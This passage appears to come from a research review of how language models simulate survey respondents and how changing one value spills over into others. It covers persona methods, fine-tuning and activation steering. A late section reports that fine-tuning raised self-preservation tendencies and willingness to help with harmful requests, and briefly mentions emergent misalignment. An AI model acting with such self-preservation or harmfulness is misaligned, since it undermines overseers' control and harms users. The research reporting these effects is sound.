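One resulting persona is a strong Democrat in his thirties who rarely follows politics. He is noticeably more liberal than his party on regulating banks but noticeably more conservative on taxes. The model gets the same description every time it answers as him, so his unusual views should persist.

The model then assigns a probability to each answer. A step called sharpening raises each probability to the power 1/0.15 and rescales the results to add up to 1, which makes the most likely answers even more likely. A 60–40 split becomes about 94–6, so the chance that two answers from the same persona agree rises from 52% to 88%.

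Finally, calibration adjusts the answers to match published survey totals, either for the whole population or for each party. Suppose 80% of simulated Democrats support a policy, compared with 60% of real ones. Calibration cuts each simulated Democrat's probability of saying yes by a quarter. A persona's 94% chance of saying yes falls to about 70%, still higher than that of a persona who started at 50%. This puts some randomness back, which is why many of the alternative personas never became as reliable as people, however much the researchers sharpened them.

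Since noise can lower the correlation error, the fairest comparison is between methods with the same reliability. The table shows the errors when every method is 90% as reliable as people. These errors are comparable only within a survey, because the surveys have different numbers of questions.

| Survey | Two samples of people | LPP, Qwen | Best alternative, Qwen | LPP, Gemma | Best alternative, Gemma |
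|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online workers | 1.10 | 1.65 | 2.15 | 1.70 | 2.16 |
| General Social Survey | 0.72 | 1.11 | 1.36 | 0.95 | 1.39 |
| Federal spending | 0.26 | 0.56 | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.60 |

LPP had the lowest error in all six comparisons, though its lead in the last one could easily be chance. Much of the error on the main survey is sampling noise, since even two groups of real people differ by 1.10. The squares of independent errors add, so removing the sampling noise leaves roughly √(1.65² − 1.10²), or 1.2, for LPP on Qwen and √(2.15² − 1.10²), or 1.8, for the best alternative. By this estimate, LPP has about a third less avoidable error than the best alternative.

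On Qwen, LPP's advantage over the usual remedies is in reliability. LPP's error in its standard setup was 1.68, within the 1.46 to 1.87 range of the usual remedies, but its personas switched sides in 7.4% of cases, close to the human 8.1%. On Gemma, they switched in only 0.4% of cases, so the method made them too stable.

### Which differences matter?

Bang and colleagues also removed or replaced one part of the method at a time, using the standard setup on the survey of online workers.

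| Version | Error, Qwen | Reliability relative to people, Qwen | Error, Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 1.68 | 0.95 | 1.84 |
| No differences on issues | 1.85 | 0.83 | 2.36 |
| No values | 1.78 | 1.02 | 1.74 |
| Differences unrelated to engagement | 1.60 | 0.84 | 1.79 |
| No sharpening | 1.50 | 0.54 | 1.83 |
| Hobbies and routines instead | 2.10 | 0.80 | 2.51 |

Differences on specific issues contribute most. Adding hobbies and routines to the description didn't help, so the benefit doesn't come from its length. Adding values helped with Qwen but not with Gemma. This may be because the program rates each value independently, even though the priorities in Schwartz's circle are linked.

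Linking the differences to engagement slightly increased the error on this survey, but it made Qwen's personas more reliable. It also helped on the federal spending survey, where Qwen's correlations were 91% as strong as the human ones with the full method and 58% as strong without the link.

Qwen itself contributes surprisingly little. When the researchers left the issue differences out of the persona and shifted the answer probabilities directly, the error on Qwen at 90% of human reliability was 1.74, almost as low as LPP's 1.65. On Gemma it was 2.46, far above LPP's 1.70, so the persona had to include the issue differences for Gemma to produce a realistic pattern.

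LPP also needs a stated difference for every issue. When Qwen's personas included views on climate, banks and infrastructure but not on veterans' care or taxes, the links involving the last two were 1.53 times too strong, almost the same as with ordinary personas (1.55). Describing someone's independent views on three issues barely made Qwen's answers on the other two more independent.

When the researchers used GPT-6.1-Sol and adjusted only for the whole population's answers, LPP had an error of 2.47, compared with 3.91 for the best alternative. But when they also matched the answers within each party, LPP did worse, at 2.22 compared with 1.91. GPT-6.1-Sol applied each stated difference to every question on that issue, which made the links between answers on the same issue about twice as strong as people's. Someone who is conservative about taxes in general might still support one particular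 tax, but this model's personas rarely made such exceptions.

Simulated people overreact to persuasion, and LPP only partly corrects this. Reading a news-style message about crime, terrorism, health care or economic stimulus shifted real people's views on that subject by an average of 0.10 standard deviations. The views of ordinary Qwen personas shifted by 0.64, and those of LPP personas by 0.39 to 0.48.

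All three surveys were American, so it isn't clear whether describing people by their differences from a party would work in countries where parties matter less. LPP also draws those differences at random, so it makes a population more varied without making any simulated person resemble a particular real one.

Shi and Haupt instead trained a model to prefer some answers over others, which Bang and colleagues say helped only partly.

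### Simulating particular people

Researchers can also learn about people's unusual views by asking them. The best-known example is the interview study that Hullman and colleagues describe, *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024). An AI interviewer talked to each of 1,052 US adults for about two hours, and the participants also completed the General Social Survey and other questionnaires. In the study's 2026 version, Claude Opus 5.5 answered as each person, given either basic facts such as age, race and politics, or the interview and that person's answers to other survey questions.

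| | Basic facts | Interview and survey | Real people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average size of correlations | 0.36 | 0.21 | 0.12 |
| First component's share of variance | 43% | 24% | 14% |
| Average correlation with ideology | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.26 |
| Spread of answers relative to people | 0.70 | 0.87 | 1 |
| Answers matching the person's own | 60.4% | 72.8% | 79.5% |

The last figure for real people is how often they gave the same answer two weeks later. The extra information reduced the simulation's correlations from 3 times the human strength to about 1.75 times. Noise in people's answers probably does not explain all of the remaining excess. On questions with ordered options, participants' answers correlated at 0.76 with their own answers two weeks later. Dividing the average human correlation of 0.12 by 0.76 to correct for noise gives about 0.16, which is still below the simulation's 0.21.

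Park and colleagues also tested personas based on a short paragraph each participant had written about themselves. Among the simulations using Claude Opus 5.5, this one had the weakest correlations between answers but also the lowest accuracy, at 59.7%. The researchers attribute the weak correlations to noise.

Much less than two hours of conversation might be enough. Simulations using only the interviews matched 69.4% of answers, and 67.1% after the researchers randomly removed 80% of each transcript. However, the interviews contained direct answers to about a tenth of the survey questions and clues to about four in ten, so they would probably help less with subjects they didn't cover.

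A larger test on new topics was less encouraging. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) built a simulation of each person, or digital twin, from their answers to more than 500 questions on personality, reasoning and economic preferences. The same people then took part in 19 new studies, ranging from hiring algorithms to luxury goods, and the researchers compared each person's answers with their twin's.

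| Information given to the model | Accuracy | Correlation with people's answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.734 | 0.08 |
| Demographics, party and ideology | 0.746 | 0.15 |
| All answers | 0.748 | 0.20 |

Accuracy here is 1 minus the average distance between the twin's answer and the person's, as a share of the scale. Random answers scored 0.629. Giving the twins hundreds of extra answers made them slightly better at distinguishing one person from another, but barely moved them closer to people's actual answers. The twins varied less than people on 154 of 164 measures. Their answers were also much closer to those of simulations given only demographic and political facts than to those of the people they represented.

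The results of these studies probably differ mainly because the personal data were more relevant to the questions in one than in the other. Park and colleagues predicted people's answers to a survey from their other answers to the same survey, whereas Peng and colleagues tested subjects remote from most of the 500 questions that supplied their personal data. Park and colleagues also used a newer model, but Peng and colleagues tried several models, including Gemini 3 Pro, and their best correlation was 0.23. Peng and colleagues' main measures compare twins with people one question at a time, so they don't show whether the links between the twins' answers were realistic.

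Telling a model about a person's relevant values may be more useful than giving it many miscellaneous facts. Abels and colleagues turned real people's answers about religion, authority and other values into short descriptions. In ten countries, models given these descriptions usually predicted average answers to other questions better than models given demographic descriptions, especially in countries such as Ghana that models usually represent poorly. The simulated answers still varied too little, and the researchers compared answers only one question at a time.

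### Training on whole questionnaires

Fine-tuning a model on survey answers can reduce variety, as Ziaei's results show, but the effect depends largely on what the model learns to predict. In *Can Persona-Prompted LLMs Emulate Subgroup Values?* (Tan, Liu and colleagues, 2026), models learned to predict the most common answer in each of 50 Singaporean subgroups, such as women of a certain religion. They also became better at predicting the most common answers in other subgroups, but the gaps in performance between subgroups widened when the researchers took the size of errors into account. Training on only the most common answers gives a model no information about disagreement within a subgroup.

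Training on one person's answers to many questions can teach a model which answers go together. Huang, Li and Shao (2026), in *Simulating Respondents, Not Single Questions*, fine-tuned two copies of a model on data from the European Social Survey. One copy learned how often people choose each answer. The other learned to predict a person's next answer from their background and earlier answers, with the questions in random order. This second copy then generated 16 complete questionnaires for each simulated person. A statistical procedure selected among these questionnaires so that the overall frequency of each answer matched the first copy's predictions, without changing any individual answer.

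The table gives the results of a test in which Qwen3.5-9B was trained on 1,000 people's answers about four values, then simulated answers about six other values. Lower numbers are better.

| Training | Error in single answers | Error in combinations of answers about one value | Error in internal consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.073 | 0.131 | 0.494 |
| Single answers | 0.054 | 0.042 | 0.406 |
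| Whole questionnaires | 0.054 | 0.022 | 0.066 |

Internal consistency (Cronbach's alpha) rises when answers to questions about the same value correlate more strongly. Models trained either way matched people's individual answers equally well, but only those trained on whole questionnaires came close to people's internal consistency. Neither measure covers links between different values, such as tradition and security. Those links are harder to guess from the questions' wording.

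Park and colleagues tested links across a much wider range of subjects. They fine-tuned Qwen3.5-27B on other participants' interviews and survey answers, including their answers to the questions the model would later predict. The fine-tuned model closed 62% to 77% of the gap between the basic simulation and real people on measures of spread, averages and correlations, compared with 49% to 64% for Claude Opus 5.5 without this training. Fine-tuning with only demographic information closed much less of the gap, so the model needed both training and detailed information about the person it was simulating.

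### A sampler without a language model

In Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė's study, a Gaussian copula matched the pattern of employees' answers as well as the best language model did. For each artificial respondent, it draws correlated numbers from a bell curve, one per question. It then converts each number into a percentile and picks the answer at that percentile among real people. For example, a draw of −0.5 is at the 31st percentile. If 40% of real people answer no to a yes-or-no question, percentiles below 40 become no, so this respondent answers no.

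A copula could recreate the in-between town from the voting example, where the votes on the street and the library correlate at 0.4. It would draw pairs of numbers with a correlation of 0.59 and turn every positive number into a yes vote. Both numbers would be positive 35% of the time, matching the share of residents who voted for both proposals.

Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė also calculated an overall score that combines the distribution of single answers, correlations, internal consistency, differences between groups and the role of work engagement in linking attitudes to performance. The copula fitted to 163 employees scored 0.824 when it simulated the other 100. The best language model scored 0.814, and the 100 employees' real answers scored 0.886. *Probable but Not Valid* (2026), an audit using the same survey, reports a difference of 0.01 between the copula and the best language model,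 with a margin of error from −0.07 to 0.09, so they are effectively tied.

The comparison slightly favors the copula, because the 163 people it learned from were also part of the full sample used for scoring. The best language model also did better on group differences and on the role of engagement, so it would beat the copula if these counted for more. But giving a copula the same background facts as the language models didn't improve its overall score on people it hadn't learned from. Those facts seem to add little information about employees' answers beyond what the copula already captures.

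A copula also did better than all six language models on Kumagae and Kaneko's respondent coverage gap, where a score of 1 means the simulation covers people as well as another human sample would.

| Source of the answers | World Values Survey | American National Election Studies |
|---|---|---|
| Another human sample | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Copula | 1.04 | 1.09 |
| Language models, adjusted to match each question's human distribution | 1.13–1.15 | 1.18–1.23 |
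| Independent answers to each question | 1.16 | 1.25 |
| Language models, unadjusted | 1.20–1.28 | 1.28–1.37 |

In these tests, the copula was fitted to the same people it was scored on, so the scores show what is possible with good data and are not a fair comparison. Still, a shortage of simulated people does not fully explain the language models' scores. Even with 10,000 simulated respondents for every 100 real ones, three of the models scored above 1. If the trend continued, they would need roughly 500,000 to 700,000 to get down to 1.

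A copula can also generate personas instead of answers. In *MetaPersona*, Ye, Li and colleagues (2026) extracted findings from more than 11,000 published studies about how traits go together, filled the gaps with a language model's estimates, and used a copula to draw combinations of traits for personas. This method avoids collecting new survey data. The personas performed well on belief in misinformation and attitudes toward AI tools, but not consistently on attitudes toward income redistribution.

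### What is left for the model to add?

The approaches differ most in the human data they need, as the table shows.

| Approach | Human data needed | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Latent-Predisposition Personas | Background facts and published survey totals, preferably by party | Needs a stated difference for every issue |
| Interviews and surveys | Detailed answers from each person | May not help with unrelated subjects |
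| Training on whole questionnaires | Many people's complete answers to related questions | Little evidence on links between different values |
| Gaussian copula | People's answers to the same questions | Can't answer a new question |

A few hundred real answers to a question can make a simulation unnecessary. *Distributional Validity of a Korean Synthetic Persona Panel* (2026) reports that it took roughly 430 to 1,730 real answers to estimate the distribution of opinion better than a corrected simulation did. Better statistical methods reduced this to between 250 and 860. Combining real and simulated answers improved on the best estimates from real answers alone by at most 0.7 percentage points.

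On new questions, though, a language model can do as well as a method trained on real answers. In Park and colleagues' study, a standard statistical predictor matched 72.6% of people's answers after learning from other participants' answers to the same questions. Claude Opus 5.5 matched 72.8% without seeing anyone's answers to those questions.

But the links between its answers were still too strong. A researcher with new questions could check for this by asking a few hundred people the same questions. With 300 respondents, chance typically moves a correlation by about 0.06, so a large exaggeration would still be visible. The researcher could then use the people's answers to fit a copula.

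## What happens to a model's other values when one is changed?

Changing one of a language model's values usually changes others too, whether a developer prompts the model, trains it further or directly changes the numbers inside it. This side effect, called spillover, partly follows the links between people's values. But it also reflects stereotypes, and some of it has little to do with the value the developer meant to change.

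### How much spillover should one expect?

People's own correlations provide a yardstick. If two values correlate at *r*, people who are one standard deviation above average on the first are typically *r* standard deviations above average on the second. A model that becomes more like those people should therefore shift as follows, with both shifts in standard deviations of people's answers:

expected shift in the second value = *r* × shift in the first value

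Suppose people rate how much they value tradition and how much they support limiting immigration on scales from 1 to 5. Both ratings average 3, with standard deviations of 1 for tradition and 1.2 for immigration, and the correlation between them is 0.3. A developer raises a model's rating of tradition from 3 to 4.5, which is 1.5 standard deviations. The expected increase in its support for limiting immigration is 0.3 × 1.5 = 0.45 standard deviations, or 0.54 points.

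| Model's new rating on immigration | Shift in standard deviations | Compared with the yardstick |
|---|---|---|
| 3.00 | 0 | No spillover |
| 3.54 | 0.45 | Same as people |
| 4.50 | 1.25 | 2.8 times too much |

Whether spillover is wanted depends on what the model is for. Someone simulating a traditional person wants the middle row on average, because it gives a coherent character that resembles real traditional people, while the last row gives a stereotype. A company that only wants its chatbot to respect family customs probably wants the first row, even though people's views on tradition and immigration are linked.

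The expected shifts in other values are usually small. Opinions on two American political issues correlate at about 0.15 on average, so moving a model by two standard deviations on one issue should move it by only 0.3 standard deviations on another. But these correlations describe differences between people. When one person changes their mind on an issue, the effect on their other views, which Converse called dynamic constraint, could be weaker or stronger than the correlations imply.

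### Personas with unusual combinations of traits

One trait in a prompt can affect how a model expresses another view, even when the prompt states that view. *Evaluating Large Language Model Biases in Persona-Steered Generation* (Liu, Diab and Fried, 2024) studied "incongruous" personas, in which one trait makes another less likely, such as a political liberal who supports higher military spending. Its analysis of a Pew survey found that 44.5% of Americans who call themselves liberal or conservative hold at least one of the ten beliefs most strongly associated with the other side.

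Seven models, including GPT-3.5 and versions of Llama 2, were given personas that each combined a demographic or political label with a stance on one issue. The models were asked to write statements that the person would agree with, and GPT-4 judged which side of the issue each statement supported. The table shows how often the statements supported the stance in the prompt.

| Type of label | No label | Label that fits the stance | Label that makes the stance unusual |
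|---|---|---|---|
| Political | 91.6% | 92.5% | 75.9% |
| Race | 89.3% | 89.1% | 81.2% |
| Gender | 83.8% | 82.8% | 78.1% |

Once we know that a person supports higher military spending, knowing that they are liberal adds no information about which side they are on, so the last two columns should be equal. Instead, the models sometimes wrote what a typical liberal or conservative would say. Even GPT-3.5, which was almost perfect when the political label matched the person's position, fell to 83.5% when it didn't.

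These models are now old, but the problem remains. *Faithful Persona Steering under Incongruity via Dual-Stream Refinement* (2026) presents a method for such personas, but reports that the model still often collapses conflicting views into one consistent type. It suggests two causes. The method's training may penalize contradictions too heavily, and most personas in the training data may hold views that fit one ideology.

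Models also fill in traits that a prompt doesn't mention. In *Are Economists Always More Introverted?* (2025), most persona prompts made a model's answers more consistent on characteristics they didn't specify. For example, the model Qwen was further right on economics as a data scientist than as the other personas, and it was an extrovert only as a music enthusiast.

Even correct information about a person's country can change many of a model's answers without making them much more realistic. In *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.4 and three other recent models 101 questions from the World Values Survey. When GPT-5.4 answered as a person from a particular country, its answers moved by an average of 0.193 on a scale from 0 to 1, but came only 0.031 closer to those of real people there. Telling it only that the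 user was from that country moved its answers by 0.166 and brought them 0.007 closer. Asking it to predict how a person from the country would answer worked better, bringing its answers 0.073 closer.

### Politics from a personality test

Personality scores alone can lead a model to assume a person's politics, religion and sexual orientation. In *The Personality Trap*, Amidei, Ferreira and colleagues (2026) gave five models 826 personality questionnaires that GPT-4o had filled in as simulated students. The models invented a person to match each questionnaire, including their gender, religion, political orientation and other background details. The researchers then changed the answers so that every person had the highest possible score for psychoticism, a trait associated with aggression and antisocial behavior, and had the models invent new people.

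| Model | Progressive, original answers | Progressive, maximum psychoticism | LGBTQ+, original answers | LGBTQ+, maximum psychoticism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 35% | 98% | 30% | 94% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 9% | 76% | 3% | 99% |
| GPT-3.5 | 16% | 39% | 0% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 37% | 70% | 0% | 3% |

The religious makeup of the people Llama 3.1 70B invented also changed, with Christians falling from 61% to zero and atheists rising from 2% to 80%.

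Some shift would be realistic, since Amidei and colleagues cite research linking psychoticism to liberal views and lower religiosity. Even a modest correlation would produce a large shift, because the original psychoticism scores averaged 0.85 out of 6 with a standard deviation of 0.97, which puts the maximum 5.3 standard deviations above average. If psychoticism and political views both roughly follow bell curves, GPT-4o's shift toward progressive politics implies a correlation of about 0.4. This is nearly twice the average correlation that Baldassarri and Gelman found between people's views on a political issue and whether they call themselves liberal or conservative.

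The shift in sexual orientation is much harder to defend. By the same calculation, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's result implies a correlation of about 0.7 between psychoticism and being LGBTQ+, but Amidei and colleagues know of no research that links the two. They warn that the models may be treating minority identities as signs of a disordered personality.

Raising neuroticism instead had milder effects. The share of progressives among GPT-4o's people rose from 35% to 48%, for example.

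### Training that spreads across topics

Fine-tuning a model on one political topic can change its answers on others. In *How Susceptible are Large Language Models to Ideological Manipulation?*, Chen, He and colleagues (2024) trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 7B on about 1,000 left-leaning or right-leaning answers about a single topic, such as immigration or race. They first removed training questions that touched on any of the other five topics in the study. GPT-4 then labeled the trained models' answers as left, neutral or right.

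Both models shifted in the intended direction on most topics, including ones they hadn't been trained on. For example, training GPT-3.5 on right-leaning answers about race made it lean strongly to the right on science. As few as 100 examples shifted the models across topics, and the effect persisted when slanted answers made up only 2% of the training data.

People's views on race and science are too weakly linked for a change in one to imply a strong lean on the other. But the study counts left and right answers and doesn't measure how far the model moved compared with the differences between people, so we can't calculate how much more the model's other views shifted than we would expect from that link.

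Training data can shift a model's political views even when it isn't openly political. Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026), in *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, trained GPT-4.1 on 200 economics answers in dry academic prose that emphasized either free markets or left-leaning ideas. The free-market version moved right on most other subjects, such as criminal justice and the environment, and the left-leaning version moved left. The shift extended to everyday preferences such as food and vacations, but answers to questions with no political association, such as whether jigsaw puzzles are relaxing, barely changed.

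The training seems to have amplified associations that GPT-4.1 had already learned. When the researchers put five of the training examples in a prompt instead of training the model on them, its answers moved in the same direction but less far.

However, some of the more alarming results may have little to do with ideology. Graham and colleagues also wrote 85 prompts that probe for hard-right views and 85 for hard-left views, and scored the answers from 0 (no extreme content) to 1.

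| Training | Extremity on hard-right prompts | Extremity on hard-left prompts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.09 | 0.11 |
| Right-leaning economics | 0.28 | 0.31 |
| Left-leaning economics | 0.17 | 0.37 |

Right-leaning training raised the score on hard-left prompts by 0.20, not much less than the 0.26 from left-leaning training. Much of the increase therefore seems to come from a greater tendency to express extreme views of any kind, at least when a prompt invites them. Comparing two models trained in opposite directions, rather than each with the original, helps separate ideological spillover from such general effects.

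*Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026) tested whether training models to favor coastal or southern sports teams would give them the politics associated with those regions. Both versions changed their answers to many political questions, but in similar ways and with no clear liberal or conservative tilt. The training may have taught the models to express opinions, which the original model declined to do. If researchers had trained only the southern version, they might have mistaken this change for regional politics.

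*Understanding and Mitigating Political Stance Cross-topic Generalization in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence about how political spillover arises inside a model. The researchers found two kinds of political neurons (small units of a model's network) in four models: general ones, which affect a model's stance on many topics, and topic-specific ones, which affect its stance on only one. If training on immigration changes the general neurons, answers on other topics will change too. The researchers' training method, which inhibits neurons, reduced this spread.

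Spillover between topics can also be useful. *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (2026) trained a model to match the distribution of people's survey answers on one topic and tested it on others. The match improved for all but one combination of topics. However, the model may have learned something more general about how people spread their answers across the options, rather than how their opinions are linked.

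### Steering from the inside

A model represents each word or word fragment it processes as a long list of numbers, called activations, which it updates in a series of layers. Activation steering changes these numbers while the model writes. To find the direction for a value, researchers typically collect pairs of answers, one that expresses the value and one that doesn't. They record the activations for each answer and subtract the average of the second group from the average of the first. They then add a multiple of this difference at one layer:

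new activations = old activations + strength × direction

Blas, Jia and Ferrara (2026), in *Psychological Steering of Large Language Models*, added a direction for sadism to Llama 3.1 8B's activations while it was writing an essay about the film *Finding Nemo*. The essay then described Nemo's father as reveling in the fear of his captive audience.

One explanation for spillover is that the directions for different values often overlap. Researchers measure the overlap with cosine similarity, which is 0 for unrelated directions and 1 for identical ones. *Spillover-Aware Multi-Value Steering for Pluralistic LLM Alignment* (Pan, Barron and colleagues, 2026) found similarities of 0.70 to 0.85 between directions for four values relevant to climate policy, including social justice and concern for future generations. It reports that Anthropic's work on persona vectors (2025) found lower similarities,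 up to 0.3 to 0.5, between directions for personality traits.

Suppose the directions for two values have a similarity of 0.7. Moving the activations one unit along the first also moves them 0.7 units along the second. To cancel the movement along the second, Pan and colleagues' method adds 1.96 units of the first direction and subtracts 1.37 units of the second. The activations then move 1.96 − 0.7 × 1.37 = 1 unit along the first direction and 0.7 × 1.96 − 1.37 = 0 units along the second.

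The same method can produce a chosen amount of spillover. If people's views on the two values correlate at 0.3, a developer who wants a human-like character could add 1.55 units of the first direction and subtract 0.78 of the second, which would move the model 0.3 along the second direction.

The effect on the model's answers is less tidy. Pan and colleagues had judges compare steered and unsteered answers from Llama 3.2 3B and say which placed more emphasis on each value. A result of 50% means steering had no effect.

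| | Steered answer emphasized the target value more | Steered answer emphasized the other values more |
|---|---|---|
| Without correction | 55.2% | 49.4% |
| With correction | 56.8% | 42.9% |

Although the directions overlap, the other values didn't become more prominent in the model's answers on average without the correction. Using the correction to cancel that overlap inside the model caused them to become less prominent.

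The similarity between steering directions also predicted side effects poorly in a larger study. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (Ong, Sim and colleagues, 2026) measured how steering affected 67 behaviors, such as conciseness and refusing requests, in three models. Between 33% and 50% of the possible side effects were statistically significant, but similarity explained at most 23% of the variation in them.

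The similarity between two behaviors can't fully predict how steering a model toward one affects the other, partly because similarity is the same in both directions and side effects often aren't. Steering Gemma 3 4B toward thoroughness made it disclose uncertainty more, but steering it toward disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Among pairs of behaviors with significant effects in both directions, 18% to 26% had effects with opposite signs. Correlations between people's traits are also the same in both directions, so they couldn't predict both effects in these pairs either.

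Ong and colleagues also found something resembling over-constraint. A single pattern, running roughly from elaborate to terse answers, explained about 64% of the variation in steering's side effects. In the models' ordinary answers, the largest pattern explained no more than 10% of the variation in the same behaviors. Steering seems to make these behaviors vary together much more than they do in normal use, though they mostly concern style rather than values.

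Activation steering can still be more precise than a role-play prompt. Kang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are the Values of LLMs Structurally Aligned with Humans?*, tested 17 values, including religiousness and achievement, in two small models. Giving the model a name, gender, job and personality type changed an average of 14.6 values in Gemma 2B and 7.7 in Llama 3 8B. Strengthening a single feature, a narrower component of the activations that a separate program extracts, changed an average of only 4.3 values in Gemma and 4.2 in Llama. The comparison favors features because a prompt that describes a whole person would be expected to change more than one value.

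### Does spillover follow the links between people's values?

Several studies have compared the pattern of spillover with human psychology, and most found a partial match. None seems to have compared the size of spillover between political values with survey correlations.

For Schwartz's values, the result depends on how researchers steer the model. In *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?* (2024), naming a value in a prompt changed the answers to questions about that value less than naming unrelated values did. In *Teaching Values to Machines* (2026), prompts that described the values produced the expected negative correlations between values on opposite sides of Schwartz's circle more consistently than prompts that only named them.

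*Steering Geometry* (Abootorabi, Saghafian and colleagues, 2026) found directions for 20 values inside Qwen3.5-9B and compared the similarities between them with Schwartz's circle. The table shows the rank correlation, which measures whether the same pairs of values are most and least similar in both.

| How researchers found the directions | Base model | Post-trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Average difference between activations | 0.46 | 0.24 |
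| Average difference between extracted features | 0.51 | 0.33 |
| Search for a direction that changes the model's answers | 0.11 | 0.06 |

The last method changed answers about the target value roughly as well as the others, so a developer who checks only that value can't tell the methods apart. But neither its directions nor its effects on the other values matched the circle. When methods that matched the circle better steered toward one value, they tended to raise compatible values and lower opposing ones.

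The lower scores in the last column suggest that post-training weakens the human-like arrangement of a model's values. But these scores compare models with an idealized circle, in which values are linked much more strongly than they are in people. Abootorabi and colleagues subtracted each value's average effects before analyzing spillover, so their results show which values move together relative to the others, but not whether they move too much.

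Studies of personality traits allow models to be compared with people. *The Illusion of Debiasing* (2026) used prompts that combine several traits and compared the links in models' answers with those in people's. DeepSeek-V3.2's pattern of links had a correlation of 0.43 with the human pattern, compared with 0.56 between human samples. Blas and colleagues found more mixed results when they steered 13 models toward or away from each of the five main personality traits and checked whether related traits moved in the direction psychologists would expect. Every effect had the expected sign in only 46% of the testable combinations of model and trait pair. The test was strict, because each combination needed four correct signs, which would happen only 6% of the time if the signs were random and independent. Agreeableness and conscientiousness moved together as expected in ten models, but neuroticism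 and conscientiousness moved in opposite directions as expected in only one.

*Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* (Hunter, Terry and colleagues, 2026) tests most directly whether changes in a model's values follow the human pattern. It builds on emergent misalignment, the earlier finding that training a model to write insecure code can make it behave badly on unrelated subjects. The researchers chose 24 traits, including cooperation, narcissism and power-seeking, and tried to strengthen each one in three models. One method was to fine-tune a model on 50 answers that displayed the trait.

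To predict how strengthening one trait through fine-tuning would affect the others, they had Claude Opus 5.5 recall how strongly the corresponding traits correlate in people, and assumed the other traits would shift in proportion to those correlations. The table compares this method with other ways of making the prediction.

| Prediction based on | Rank correlation with actual spillover |
|---|---|
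| The same training in other models | 0.71 |
| A prompt asking the same model to show the trait | 0.58 |
| The average effect of training on other traits | 0.58 |
| Correlations between people's traits | 0.32 |
| The reverse effect, from the second trait to the first | 0.18 |

Correlations between people's values help predict how training a model on one trait changes its other values, but the predictions are considerably better if you ignore the target trait and assume that all training has similar side effects. Hunter and colleagues call these shared side effects drift. In Qwen3.5-9B, drift made the model more like its base version, as though any fine-tuning partly undid its post-training.

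Across all the methods, traits that the researchers didn't target typically moved about a quarter as much as the target did. This figure isn't comparable to a human correlation of about 0.25, because the researchers scaled each trait by how much it varied across models and prompts, not across people. The human correlations also come from Claude's memory of the research, so they may be wrong. And 50 answers written to display one trait will probably display others too, so some of the movement in other traits may come from the examples and not from links inside the model.

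Predictions based on human psychology can be wrong in ways that matter for safety. Training the models to be cooperative made them less agreeable, less caring toward users and more willing to help with harmful requests, whereas cooperative people tend to be agreeable and caring. Training them to claim sentience increased their tendency toward self-preservation more than any other harmless-looking change. Hunter and colleagues therefore recommend repeating safety tests after any fine-tuning, even when the trait it targets seems harmless.

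## How well can a person's values be inferred from a few answers?

A few answers help predict a person's views on closely related questions, but they are much less useful for predicting the rest of that person's values. A system that overestimates how closely values are linked can predict worse than one that ignores the links.

An AI assistant that adapts to its user has only a few of the user's choices and remarks to go on, such as a preference for one reply over another or a comment about taxes. To guess what the user would want in other situations, it has to rely on assumptions about which values go together.

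### What a wrong assumption costs

Suppose an assistant knows a user's answer to one question, *x*, and has to predict their answer to another, *y*. Both are on a standardized scale, with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The true correlation is *r*, but the assistant assumes it is *s*, so it predicts *s* × *x*. Its mean squared error is

average of (*y* − *sx*)² = 1 − 2*rs* + *s*²

This equals (1 − *r*²) + (*s* − *r*)². The first term is unavoidable error, and the second is the error added by assuming the wrong correlation.

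| Assumed correlation | Error if the true correlation is 0.2 | Error if the true correlation is 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (guess the average) | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.2 | 0.96 | 0.80 |
| 0.4 | 1.00 | 0.68 |
| 0.6 | 1.12 | 0.64 |
| 0.8 | 1.32 | 0.68 |

When two answers are weakly correlated, using one to predict the other helps little, and overestimating the correlation can make the prediction much worse. If the true correlation is 0.2, knowing one answer can reduce the error from 1.00 to 0.96 at best, while assuming a correlation of 0.8 raises it to 1.32. Using the correlation increases the error whenever the assumed value is more than double the true one. If the true correlation is 0.6, assuming 0.8 makes little difference.

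Models sometimes exaggerate links by more than this. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) compared real respondents in two large surveys with respondents simulated by four models. Political leaning explained about 1.5% of the variation in real Americans' confidence in banks, but up to 67% of the variation in the simulated answers. These shares correspond to correlations of about 0.12 and 0.82, and an assistant that relied on the stronger link would have an error of about 1.47. This case is extreme, but in five of seven comparisons by Bang and colleagues, simulated opinions on different subjects were more than twice as strongly correlated as real ones.

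### Who bears the error

Overestimating the correlation between two values mostly harms predictions about people whose views don't follow the usual pattern. Suppose religiosity and opposition to income redistribution correlate at 0.2. Ruth is 1.5 standard deviations more religious than average, but her opposition to redistribution is 1 standard deviation below average. An assistant that assumes a correlation of 0.8 predicts that her opposition is 1.2 standard deviations above average. It is off by 2.2, for a squared error of 4.84. With the correct correlation it would predict 0.3, for a squared error of 1.69, and guessing the average would give a squared error of 1.

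Ruth's neighbor is equally religious, but his opposition to redistribution is 1 standard deviation above average. Assuming a correlation of 0.8 gives a squared error of 0.04 for him, compared with 0.49 for the correct correlation. He would therefore find the assistant very perceptive, even though it would badly misjudge Ruth.

People like Ruth aren't rare. If both views follow bell curves and correlate at 0.2, 44% of people are above average on one and below average on the other.

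| Assumed correlation | Error for people whose views fit the link (56%) | Error for people whose views cross it (44%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.11 | 0.86 |
| 0.2 | 0.85 | 1.10 |
| 0.8 | 0.62 | 2.23 |

Even with the correct correlation, predictions for people like Ruth are somewhat worse than guessing the average. Exaggerating the correlation roughly doubles the error for them but improves predictions for everyone else.

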